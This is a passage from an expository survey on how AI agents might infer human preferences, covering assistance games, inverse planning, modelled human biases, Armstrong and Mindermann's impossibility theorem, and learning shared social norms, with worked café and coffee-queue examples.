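*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with inferring a person's reward function and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. Second, the approach assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants the robot to learn would do better to demonstrate things to it. For example, making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot where the spare beans are.

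Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given both players' actions
- a set of possible values for θ, which stands for what the human wants
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ
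- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor

Only the human knows θ. The human and the robot receive the same reward, so the robot does well only if the human does. Nobody has to instruct the robot to learn or the human to teach, because both benefit. The robot can start helping before it is certain of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot that helps prepare a meal while still working out which recipe the person has in mind.

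In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The robot's items are worth 4.1 more, and she loses only 0.02 on her own. In general, making two staples leads to a total value of 92 × (1 − θ), making two paperclips to 92 × θ, and making one of each to 51. She should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An observer who assumed she was maximising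 the value of her own two items would take one of each to mean that θ was exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot then navigates alone. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot learned more from a simulated human who chose instructive routes than from one who took the best route for herself. It learned best when it assumed the human was moderately reliable. It can't learn anything from her behaviour if it assumes she acts at random, and if it assumes she always acts perfectly, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best route.

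The theory's results on optimal play assume that the two players can agree on a strategy in advance, as if somebody could program them both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is "clearly infeasible in reality". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses cognitive models of people to describe more realistically how the human will play.

### Goals about other people's goals

Much of what people do makes sense only in light of what somebody else wants. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), extend inverse planning to such cases by putting one person's expected reward inside another's:

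R_helper = ρ × E[R_other] − cost

The number ρ measures how much the helper cares about the other person, and it is negative for someone who wants to get in the way. Suppose waving the woman over to the free counter takes a barista 1 unit of effort and saves her 5. If ρ is 0.5, waving is worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 to him, so he does it, but if ρ is 0.1, it is worth −0.5 and he doesn't. An observer who sees him wave can infer something about ρ, even without knowing what the woman wants, by considering each of her possible goals.

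To test their inverse planning model, Ullman and colleagues asked 20 adults to watch a large and a small character in a maze and say whether the large one was after a flower, after a tree, helping the small one or hindering it. They compared the answers with their own model and with a rival that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the characters. The overall correlations were close, at 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. But the cue model was worse at telling help from hindrance (0.44, against 0.73 for inverse planning), and when it was fitted to scenes without a movable boulder and tested on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42. Pushing someone towards a flower and clearing a boulder out of their way look quite different but have the same effect on that character's chances of reaching its goal. This result supports the argument about change that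 opened the case for goals.

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, studied teams whose members must infer each other's goals during a task. The theory of mind in the title is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The researchers simulated a Medic and an Explorer who search a grid for victims and can evacuate them only together. The Explorer's true reward function gave a weight of 0.25 to approaching a Medic who called for help, 0.25 to searching and 0.5 to evacuating. They then tried to recover these weights from 16 recorded missions, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning under four assumptions about how each character had modelled its teammate.

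| What the Explorer supposedly believed about the Medic's rewards | Answering calls | Searching | Evacuating | Mismatch with observed behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true rewards | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| The exact opposite | no stable answer | no stable answer | no stable answer | – |
| True, opposite or none, updated by observation | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.13 |
| None, task only or social only, updated by observation | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.26 |

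The last column adds up the differences between the recorded behaviour and the behaviour that the recovered weights would produce. Simulating the true rewards again gives a mismatch of 2.25 by chance alone, so small differences in this column mean little. When the teammate was assumed to have the opposite rewards, the weights never settled, because no reward function could fit the behaviour of someone cooperating with a teammate who wanted the mission to fail.

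Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of teammate models is "paramount" to recovering the true rewards, but their results suggest that a good choice isn't enough. Even with the Medic's true rewards, the method found that the Explorer hardly cared about calls for help. With a slightly different set of possibilities, it found that answering calls mattered more to the Explorer than everything else combined. All three sets of weights reproduce the Explorer's behaviour fairly well. An agent that only had to predict the Explorer could use any of them, but an agent trying to give the Explorer what it valued would act differently depending on which set it used. Because the characters were programs, the inferred rewards could be compared with the true ones, which would not be possible with people.

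People also form beliefs about the agent's goals, and the agent can take those into account. Yu and colleagues paired 400 people with several kinds of AI partner in a game where both players had to reach matching shapes without communicating. The most successful partner was trained on the assumption that the human would try to infer its goal from its moves. It did significantly better than a partner trained on a model of human behaviour alone.

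### What the modeller has to supply

In inverse planning, the modeller builds in many assumptions about what people want, although the method can appear to infer their goals from observation alone. These assumptions enter the model in three places.

The prior over goals is the most visible assumption. In the café, the inference depended heavily on the assumption that few people like waiting. In the office-supplies game, a robot that has to act before seeing anything bases its choice on the average θ in its prior. It makes 50 of each item if the average is 0.5, but 90 staples and no paperclips if the average is 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that both players know the prior, and their proofs hold whatever it contains.

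The modeller also chooses which goals to consider. Baker and colleagues observe that a more complicated goal can always fit the evidence better. If a man strays from his usual way home, perhaps he wanted to pass the market, and if he strays again, perhaps the post office too. A model that allows every such explanation will treat every wrong turn as deliberate. Baker and colleagues guard against this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a detour counts as deliberate only if it is long or recurs from different starting points. But they needed one kind of goal to match people's judgements in their first two experiments and another kind in the third, so somebody still has to decide which kind suits a given setting.

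The assumption of rough efficiency is the easiest to overlook because it seems to be about means and not ends, but it requires the modeller to decide what to penalize. Baker and colleagues penalize a character as much for standing still as for taking a step, to represent a desire for steady progress. Ullman and colleagues penalize standing still a tenth as much as a step. This choice matters in one of Ullman and colleagues' scenes, where the small character is already close to the flower and the large one nudges it a step nearer. People saw this as help. The model did not classify it as help, because the small character would probably have reached the flower anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. People apparently consider a friendly gesture worth making even when it isn't needed, which a model that counts only effort and arrivals leaves out.

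The café customer raises the same problem. The modeller can explain her waiting by adding a penalty for pushing in, but that puts the norm into the reward function. Someone who holds that goals carry the meaning can readily accept this, since people also want to behave properly. The agent still has to learn what behaving properly involves, and it can't learn that from distances on a map.

Assuming efficiency is also a poor way to predict what people do from moment to moment. Yu and colleagues told 190 people which goal to reach on a small grid and recorded their moves. A model that assumed the shortest path predicted 45% of moves by people whose data was held back for testing, while a neural network trained on other people's moves predicted 79%. Some of the gap may come from ties, since going up and then right is often as short as going right and then up. Even so, knowing these people's goals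 left a lot to learn about how they would pursue them, which counts in Heitzig and Potham's favour.

### Learning the planner and the list of goals

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) train a neural network, the ToMnet, on the behaviour of many simulated characters to predict what a character will do next. One part of the network condenses a character's past episodes into a short list of numbers, a second part does the same for the current episode, and a third uses both to predict the character's next move or which objects it will pick up. The method doesn't specify a planner, infer a reward function or assume that the characters are rational.

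In their simplest experiment, training on a population of characters takes the place of the prior. Each character chose at random among five actions with its own fixed probabilities, which Rabinowitz and colleagues drew from a distribution with a parameter α. When α is small, most characters nearly always repeat one action, and when it is large, their actions vary. After a character steps left once, the correct probability that its next action is also a step left is (1 + α) / (1 + 5α), which is 96% for α = 0.01 and 25% for α = 3. Networks trained on 1,000 characters from such a population came close to the correct answers without being given the formula. In later experiments, the ToMnet learned to predict the choices of characters that planned towards goals, and of characters with false beliefs about where things were.

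So the modeller's assumptions now enter through the choice of training population. A network trained on café customers would predict that they queue, and it could do so without representing whether they wanted to. That is an advantage for prediction. But an assistant has to determine what would count as helping someone, and a forecast of their next action doesn't provide that information.

More recent work keeps the structure of inverse planning but uses language models for parts of it. In 2023 Ying and colleagues used GPT-3 to estimate how likely a person with a given plan was to say a particular instruction. They combined this with an ordinary planner for the actions to assign probabilities to goals from a list that was still fixed. These probabilities correlated 0.96 with human observers' judgements. Instructions such as a request for the blue key also let both the model and the observers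 identify the goal sooner.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also replaces the planner with a language model. For each combination of goal and belief, the language model estimates the probability of every observed action, and the method picks the combination with the highest total likelihood. The procedure is the same as in the courtyard example, except that the 73% would come from patterns in text instead of from counting steps. This could make the model of the person more realistic, since text records habits and courtesies as well as shortest routes, but it also obscures which assumptions about people the agent is using.

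*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals, so the robot has to come up with possible goals for the person while working with them. One comparison gives the robot the complete list from the start, to measure how much knowing it helps. Others let the robot use only conversation or only the person's past actions. In another, a language model chooses sensible next actions without any explicit belief about goals, which tests whether an assistant needs such a belief.

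A language model can also do the whole inference in prose, as in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), where the tasks include working out what arrangement of blocks someone is building. After three moves that put block A on S and C on A, the model correctly favoured the goal containing that stack. After a single move, placing O on R, it identified which goals fitted the move but still rated every candidate as equally likely, on the grounds that one action was too little evidence. From the same move, inverse planning would favour goals that need O on R over goals that require moving O again.

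### Biases inside the planner

An agent can infer goals from behaviour without assuming that people plan well. People misremember, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs, and an agent that assumes good planning will mistake the results for preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, include known biases in their model of how a person plans, and infer those biases together with what the person wants.

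The bias they study most closely is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d steps away shrinks by a factor of 1 / (1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Someone with this bias may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. This explains why people abandon plans as a temptation gets closer. Suppose a doughnut gives a woman 6 units of pleasure at once and 4 units of regret a step later, while a vegetarian meal gives her 1 unit of pleasure at once and 4 more a step later. The meal is better in total, by 5 units to 2. If k = 1 and she starts 5 steps from the doughnut shop and 7 from the vegetarian café, the meal is worth 0.57 to her and the doughnut 0.43, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop, and at its door the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal 1.33, so she goes in.

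Evans and colleagues distinguish between a naive planner, who doesn't foresee this, and a sophisticated one, who takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Their algorithm applies Bayes' rule jointly to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner. In one test, a simulated person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version without the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The algorithm handles false beliefs in the same way. If someone walks towards a noodle shop that has closed, it allows for the possibility that the person likes noodles and doesn't know about the closure.

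Human judges reason similarly. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the route that ends at the doughnut shop or the one that avoids it, and the judges gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But they had already seen the same character go to the vegetarian café twice, so they had good reason to think she preferred it.

This is a strong answer to the claim that irrational people can't be modelled as having goals. It works for biases that somebody has thought of and can write down, though a probability of 0.59 after three meals leaves a lot of uncertainty. The answer also depends on how "prefers" is defined. Evans and colleagues say the woman prefers the café if it gives her more in total, with nothing discounted for delay. By that definition, she is making a mistake when she walks into the doughnut shop. Someone else might take her choice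 at the door as the best evidence of what she wants, and regard her earlier plan as the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that observing more of her meals would not settle which interpretation is right.

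## Third view: behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

The third view holds that the dispute over what the woman at the doughnut shop prefers arises because behaviour alone cannot show which actions are mistakes, and that no cleverer method of inference will change this. A model of a human can only get its meaning from somebody's judgement of what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann put the argument into mathematical form.

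### Any reward fits any behaviour

To make the agent's task as easy as possible, they assume it knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, with p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The café customer's queueing is therefore compatible even with caring only about stamps.

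Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that limits how well an agent can play safe when it can't identify the reward. The regret of a policy is how far its expected total reward falls short of the best possible. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. For any reward function R, the agent's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst expected totals under R, so one of them must be at least half that gap. The R with the widest gap gives the bound, because that gap is the largest regret possible.

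Suppose an assistant can leave the woman in the queue or send her to the counter, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If it picks the wrong one, she is 2 worse off than if it had picked the right one. Tossing a coin reduces this loss to 1 on average, and no other policy guarantees a smaller average loss.

So far, this is not very worrying. Both results hold because the planner could be anything, and most possible planners are absurd. Scientists also face endless absurd hypotheses, and they handle this by preferring simple ones.

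### Why simplicity doesn't help

Surprisingly, the paper finds that a preference for simplicity does not rule out the absurd pairs, because some of them are very simple. One uses a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and another uses the opposite planner, which takes the action with the lowest.

| Planner | Reward function | Why she queues | What an assistant serving that reward would do |
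| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She would do so whatever she wanted | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Queueing is exactly what she wants | Keep her doing what she does already |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always picks the worst option | Stop her doing whatever she would have done |

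Under the first two pairs, nothing she does is a mistake, and under the third, everything is. Observing her for longer can't rule out any of the three. If the café puts up a sign and she switches to the free counter, π already included that switch, so all three pairs still fit her behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A program that produces the simplest pair fitting her behaviour can run that pair's planner on its reward function to obtain π. With a few more symbols, it can attach a reward of zero to π, or a reward of 1 for following it. Each pair in the table is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

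Reversing the reward gives an explanation that is about as simple. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. If one explanation is that the woman wants fast coffee and usually queues from habit, the reversed explanation is that she wants slow coffee but acts just as she would under the first explanation. A program that looks for the highest reward is about as long as one that looks for the lowest, so we can't decide between the two explanations by preferring the simpler one.

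These results about length are proven only for programming languages that can briefly express steps such as "run this planner" and "reverse the sign". Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language reasonable, but concede that nobody has settled on a general definition of "reasonable". One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the explanation most people would give.

Their full conclusion also requires the sensible pair to be longer than the absurd ones, which they offer only as an informal conjecture. This conjecture matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. If the sensible pair were the simplest, a rival ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less probable.

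They support the conjecture partly with the anchoring bias, in which people offer more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number. A sensible pair must specify how strong the bias is, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This doesn't show much, since any program that predicts people's offers has to include the strength of the bias for each good anyway. Their better argument is that a sensible pair must also record which patterns are biases and which are tastes, and that people disagree about this across cultures and even change their own answers over time. But if the brain really produces behaviour through wants and plans, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain them, though nobody has shown whether it does.

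The mirror image is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. It is also the easiest to dismiss in practice, by assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by accident. Ordinary cases are harder to dismiss. With the habit used earlier, a woman in a hurry joins the queue on 76.1% of visits. So does a woman who likes waiting but is so distracted on 47% of visits that she picks a side at random. Neither explanation is absurd, and an assistant should treat the two women differently.

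Several repairs fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not count against the indifferent planner, because it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex rules out the three pairs in the table, but not a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest. Armstrong's *reward learning summary* mentions a prior that favours planners that would score highly on many different reward functions. That would count against both the indifferent planner and the mirror images. But it favours a perfect planner most, and a perfect planner combined with a reward of 1 for whatever she does reproduces her behaviour exactly.

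### The older ambiguity of rewards

Researchers had long known that behaviour doesn't fix a reward function, and it is easy to confuse that problem with this one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the planner is known. The person follows a version of the Boltzmann formula with λ in place of 1/β. They prove that the reward functions compatible with her policy are exactly those of the form

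R(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[ v(s′) ]

where v can assign any number to each state. Counting shows why some freedom has to remain. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers.

Suppose a woman joins the queue on half her visits. She may find the queue and the counter equally pleasant and the coffee equally good. Or she may find the queue 9 points worse than the counter, but the coffee it leads to 10 points better. If γ is 0.9, the better coffee is worth an extra 9 points to her when she arrives, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. We could tell them apart by watching a second customer with the same tastes but a γ of 0.5. With λ = 1, she would join the queue half the time under the first explanation. Under the second, she would join it about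 2% of the time, because the better coffee would be worth only an extra 5 points to her when she arrives.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. If two people have the same reward function but their discounting or surroundings differ enough, their behaviour reveals that function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect their choices. Beliefs can be as hard to identify as rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game, where one can assume the reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, then estimate the player's beliefs.

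These remedies all rely on something already known about the person, usually the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's agent doesn't know the planner, and watching the woman in more cafés won't reveal it, because a planner can produce different behaviour in each one.

### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that facts about what is the case can never establish what ought to be. Behaviour plays the part of the "is" and the reward function that of the "ought". In terms of probability, the agent needs to know how likely the policy is under each reward function:

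P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and it has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior over planners.

The comparison with Hume is a little loose. What the woman wants is arguably a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it, and whether she ought to have it is a further question. In *Normative assumptions*, his essay on regret, Armstrong holds that there is no such fact to find. He defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two planner–reward pairs with the same policy. He thinks such assumptions are part of what defines a person's reward, so they can't be true or false, only better or worse as definitions by our own judgement.

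Boltzmann rationality is an assumption of this kind, and so is Evans and colleagues' definition of what the woman prefers. The theorem doesn't show that methods built on such assumptions fail.

### Regret, emotions and stories

If someone has to supply assumptions, an obvious source is how people recognise their own mistakes. Armstrong starts with regret, meaning the emotion rather than the technical quantity above. In his example, a coin toss decides whether a man receives a sword or an iPhone. The man says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone.

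Let *a* be how much more he values the sword than the phone, which may be negative. Let *b* be how much he prefers saying "happy" to "unhappy" in general, and let *c* and *d* be what the sword and the phone respectively add to that preference. If he is fully rational, his behaviour implies that b + c ≥ 0 and b + d ≤ 0. If he is perfectly anti-rational, both inequalities reverse. Neither case constrains *a*, because he had no say in which present he got. We can infer from his behaviour only which words he likes to say.

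If expressions of regret are accurate, then *a* can't be negative, and he values the sword at least as much as the phone. He could still be anti-rational, meaning that he wanted the sword, wanted to lie about it, and failed. To exclude that, Armstrong lets him act to improve his chances of getting the sword. If he tries to get it and then says he wanted it, the anti-rational explanation needs a planner that is rational about getting presents but anti-rational about speech. That is more complicated, so favouring simplicity, which doesn't help by itself, does help when combined with the assumption about regret.

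The assumption fails when the present comes from a beloved aunt who is in the room. Armstrong acknowledges that regret is reliable only in some settings, and that a long list of exceptions would lose the benefit of simplicity. He suggests asking people when their expressed regrets are genuine, which requires trusting those answers instead.

In a companion essay, also titled *Normative assumptions*, he extends the idea to stated judgements, emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. He imagines three versions of an experiment in which something raises the price a person will pay. The cause is a random number in the first, a private compliment from the seller in the second, and a compliment that the whole world will see in the third. He would call the first effect a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same in all three, but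 the causes differ in whether they are the sort of thing people think matters to them.

A reader's comment below the essay applies this to the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with inconsistent preferences steadily poorer. Someone who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment. Philosophers often treat the money pump as proof of irrationality, but calling the losses a mistake assumes that people don't enjoy the trades.

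### A short assumption for a complicated reward

One might fear that describing what people want by way of assumptions would take as long as writing out their wants directly. In *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong gives a formal example to show otherwise. Let C be the program that runs some agent, and let an assumption α scan it for three things:

- a part C_R that takes a history of events and returns a number
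- a part C_p that takes C_R and a history and returns an action
- a guarantee that C chooses its actions by running C_p on C_R and the history so far

If α finds all three, it returns the reward function that C_R computes. Otherwise it returns zero. No program can make these checks correctly for every possible C, but α will succeed for many. If a robot customer had a million lines of code describing its taste in coffee, an α about a page long could still pick them out.

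Armstrong acknowledges that α would return zero if run on a human brain. He wants a more elaborate version that works on people, even if it fails on everything else. The example shows that the assumption can be much shorter than the reward, though this was easy here because the programmer had already put the reward in a separate part.

### Agreement and looking inside

People largely agree about which of one another's actions are mistakes. Hardly anybody thinks, for example, that anchoring shows that people value random numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement doesn't make the impossibility merely theoretical. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically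 different ways, and work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Still, the agreement makes the problem much smaller. Whether most people would call something a mistake is an ordinary fact that an agent can learn. The modeller then only has to assume that the agent should treat such judgements as authoritative. That assumption seems reasonable for a habit of queueing beside a free counter, but it is riskier where a majority regards somebody's unusual tastes as errors.

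Another reply is that behaviour isn't the only evidence of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this themselves, using the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money, has estimated her chances from the cards, and thinks she will win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, has judged her chances from his manner, and thinks she will lose. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions but predict the same call. Anyone who could see how she reasoned would know immediately which was right.

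This reply succeeds against the theorem, which concerns only policies. But the example labels its variables with names like "card estimate", and neurons have no such labels. Someone has to establish which brain activity represents a want and which represents a belief, and there may be no separate part of the brain that corresponds to either. Brain data could make some explanations of the café queue much less likely, but we would still need a theory of what preferences are to say which remaining activity is the woman's preference.

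### Will a few examples do?

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few cases, such as "this instance of anchoring is a bias", and the program forms roughly the right categories from them. It can then use psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia. Until then, such texts are only more behaviour to predict. A program can predict that a psychologist will write "anchoring is a bias" without treating the sentence as information about anchoring.

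In the pessimistic scenario, the brain has no clear division that corresponds to the labels. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. A program trained on a few labelled examples would match them but go wrong where there were no labels. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories are badly defined.

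In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences, and a program could attribute the difference to bias. This would reduce the number of labels needed. But it assumes that people want the same things when they act as when they approve, and the programmer must still decide whether the actions or the approval are less biased. The approval may be the more biased of the two, for example if a man who enjoys spending picked up his approval of thrift from his parents.

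### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions a program needs to infer what a demonstrator wants. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half also acted with Boltzmann noise. The program modelled the demonstrator's planner with a neural network that imitates step-by-step planning. It adjusted the network, the rewards or both until they reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour.

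To score each method, Shah and colleagues let a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it earned.

| What the program assumes about the planner | Share of the possible reward, averaged over the 12 demonstrators |
| --- | --- |
| It is perfect | 67% |
| It is Boltzmann rational | 80% |
| It is the same as in 7,000 other mazes where the rewards are known | 90% |
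| It is close to perfect (the network starts that way and then adapts) | 86% |
| Nothing, except that it works the same way in every maze | 3% |

The last row is a small example of the impossibility result. The version without a starting assumption learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour better than the version that started near perfect. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the other version. The gap was similar for the biased demonstrators.

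Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about learned planners because the network planned imprecisely. An exact planner that wrongly assumed the demonstrators were perfect recovered 96% to 99% of the reward from most of the noiseless biased demonstrators, more than any learned planner did. With noisy demonstrators, it sometimes recovered less than 10%.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the planner and trains a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The method comes close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' mazes for every kind of demonstrator. In a test with a simulated robot arm, it inferred rewards from gestures that only reached towards a goal. A second robot using those rewards picked up an object and carried it 82% of the way to the goal, against 90% for a robot trained on the true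 rewards. The method also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place. Labelled rewards thus solve even the mirror-image problem, since a network trained on enough perverse planners and their true goals can learn to infer the opposite of what their behaviour suggests.

The normative assumption is now in the labels, and the method needs many of them. On the harder arm task, with demonstrations that circled a wrong position, the method scored 78% with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labelled situations per task, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 situations per task. Where the labels didn't cover a region that the robot later explored, the inferred rewards were sometimes badly wrong, much as in Armstrong's pessimistic scenario. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that people behave the same way after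 training as during it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that most work on human error makes a similar assumption, which fails for anyone still learning.

The programmer of a simulated arm knows its true reward because he wrote it. Researchers can assign a person a task and observe her mistakes, but these may not be the mistakes she makes when pursuing her own goals. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead studies whether designers can get people to express their preferences in the way the program already assumes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that requests further demonstrations aimed at whatever the first ones may have neglected. The robot fits separate rationality parameters to each batch but a single reward function to both. If the person acts differently the second time, the model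 can only explain this as her paying attention to something she had overlooked, never as a change in what she wants.

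## Fourth view: shared norms and values are what the agent should model

The first three views all start with one person's habits, goals or mistakes. On the fourth view, an agent watching the café should start with the queue, because the customers share that practice and an agent that studied each of them separately could easily miss it. Heitzig and Potham's agent needs to know about norms only to predict what people will do. Supporters of the fourth view also want the agent to follow those norms itself.

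### Norms as rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, formalize this idea. They begin with a Markov game, in which several agents act in the same world and each has its own reward function. They add a set of possible norms to get a norm-augmented Markov game. Each norm is a function that takes the record of what an agent has done and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 otherwise.

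Norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition always rules out actions with a certain effect, such as stepping onto a square that has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a required result and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

The agents still want things for themselves. But each also pays an internal cost for breaking a norm, and it weights that cost by how probable it thinks the norm is:

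R′ = R − Σ P(n) × cost(n) × broken(n)

R is the ordinary reward for an action, the sum runs over every possible norm n, and broken(n) is the 1 or 0 that the norm returns. Suppose a robot gains 5 units by walking up to the free counter, but loses 20 if there is a norm against doing so. If it puts the probability that the norm exists at 10%, the expected loss is 2 and it goes to the counter. At 30%, the expected loss is 6 and it joins the queue.

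Working this out for every combination of norms would take too long, so the agents in the experiments used one of two shortcuts. Some obeyed any norm whose probability passed a threshold. Others picked a set of norms at random, in proportion to their probabilities, obeyed it for a few steps and then picked again. All of them pursued their own rewards while obeying the prohibitions until something triggered an obligation, and then planned how to fulfil it.

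### One norm can explain many people

To learn the norms, an agent watches what others do and applies Bayes' rule to each possible norm:

P(n | a) ∝ P(a | n) × P(n)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent rescales the results so that the probabilities of the norm existing and not existing add up to one. It finds P(a | n) by calculating the action values of somebody who follows the norm and putting them into the Boltzmann formula. Such a person rarely breaks the norm, so the norm becomes more probable whenever people pass up something they would otherwise have taken.

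The café example shows what the agent gains from modelling norms. In the original version, a woman in a hurry valued the free counter at 10 and the queue at 5, and her queueing raised the probability that she likes waiting from 1% to 60%. Now suppose the agent also considers a norm against going to the free counter, again with a prior of 1%, and that this norm would reduce the counter's value to her from 10 to 0. Under the norm, she queues with probability 99.3%. A taste for waiting predicts her queueing with the same probability, so the agent can't choose between the two explanations after seeing one customer.

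Then a second customer queues. A shared norm still requires only one unlikely assumption, while separate tastes for waiting require two. The norm is now 100 times as probable as the two tastes, and after a third customer it is 10,000 times as probable as three. (A broken coffee machine at the second counter would explain the crowd just as well, and this kind of confusion turns out to be common.)

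Two assumptions simplify the calculation. The agent assumes that everyone shares the same norms and plans within them, which lets it pool its observations of different people. It also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain. Otherwise it would have to work out what each person believes about the norms, including what they had concluded from watching the agent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan concede that the others may be just as unsure as the agent. Even with both assumptions, the 68 possible norms in their experiments can be combined in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways, so the agent updates its belief about each norm separately, as if no other norm existed.

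Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume a Boltzmann planner in their calculation. But the agent has less to find out. For example, it can join the queue without determining whether the woman enjoys being in it.

### The orchard and the river

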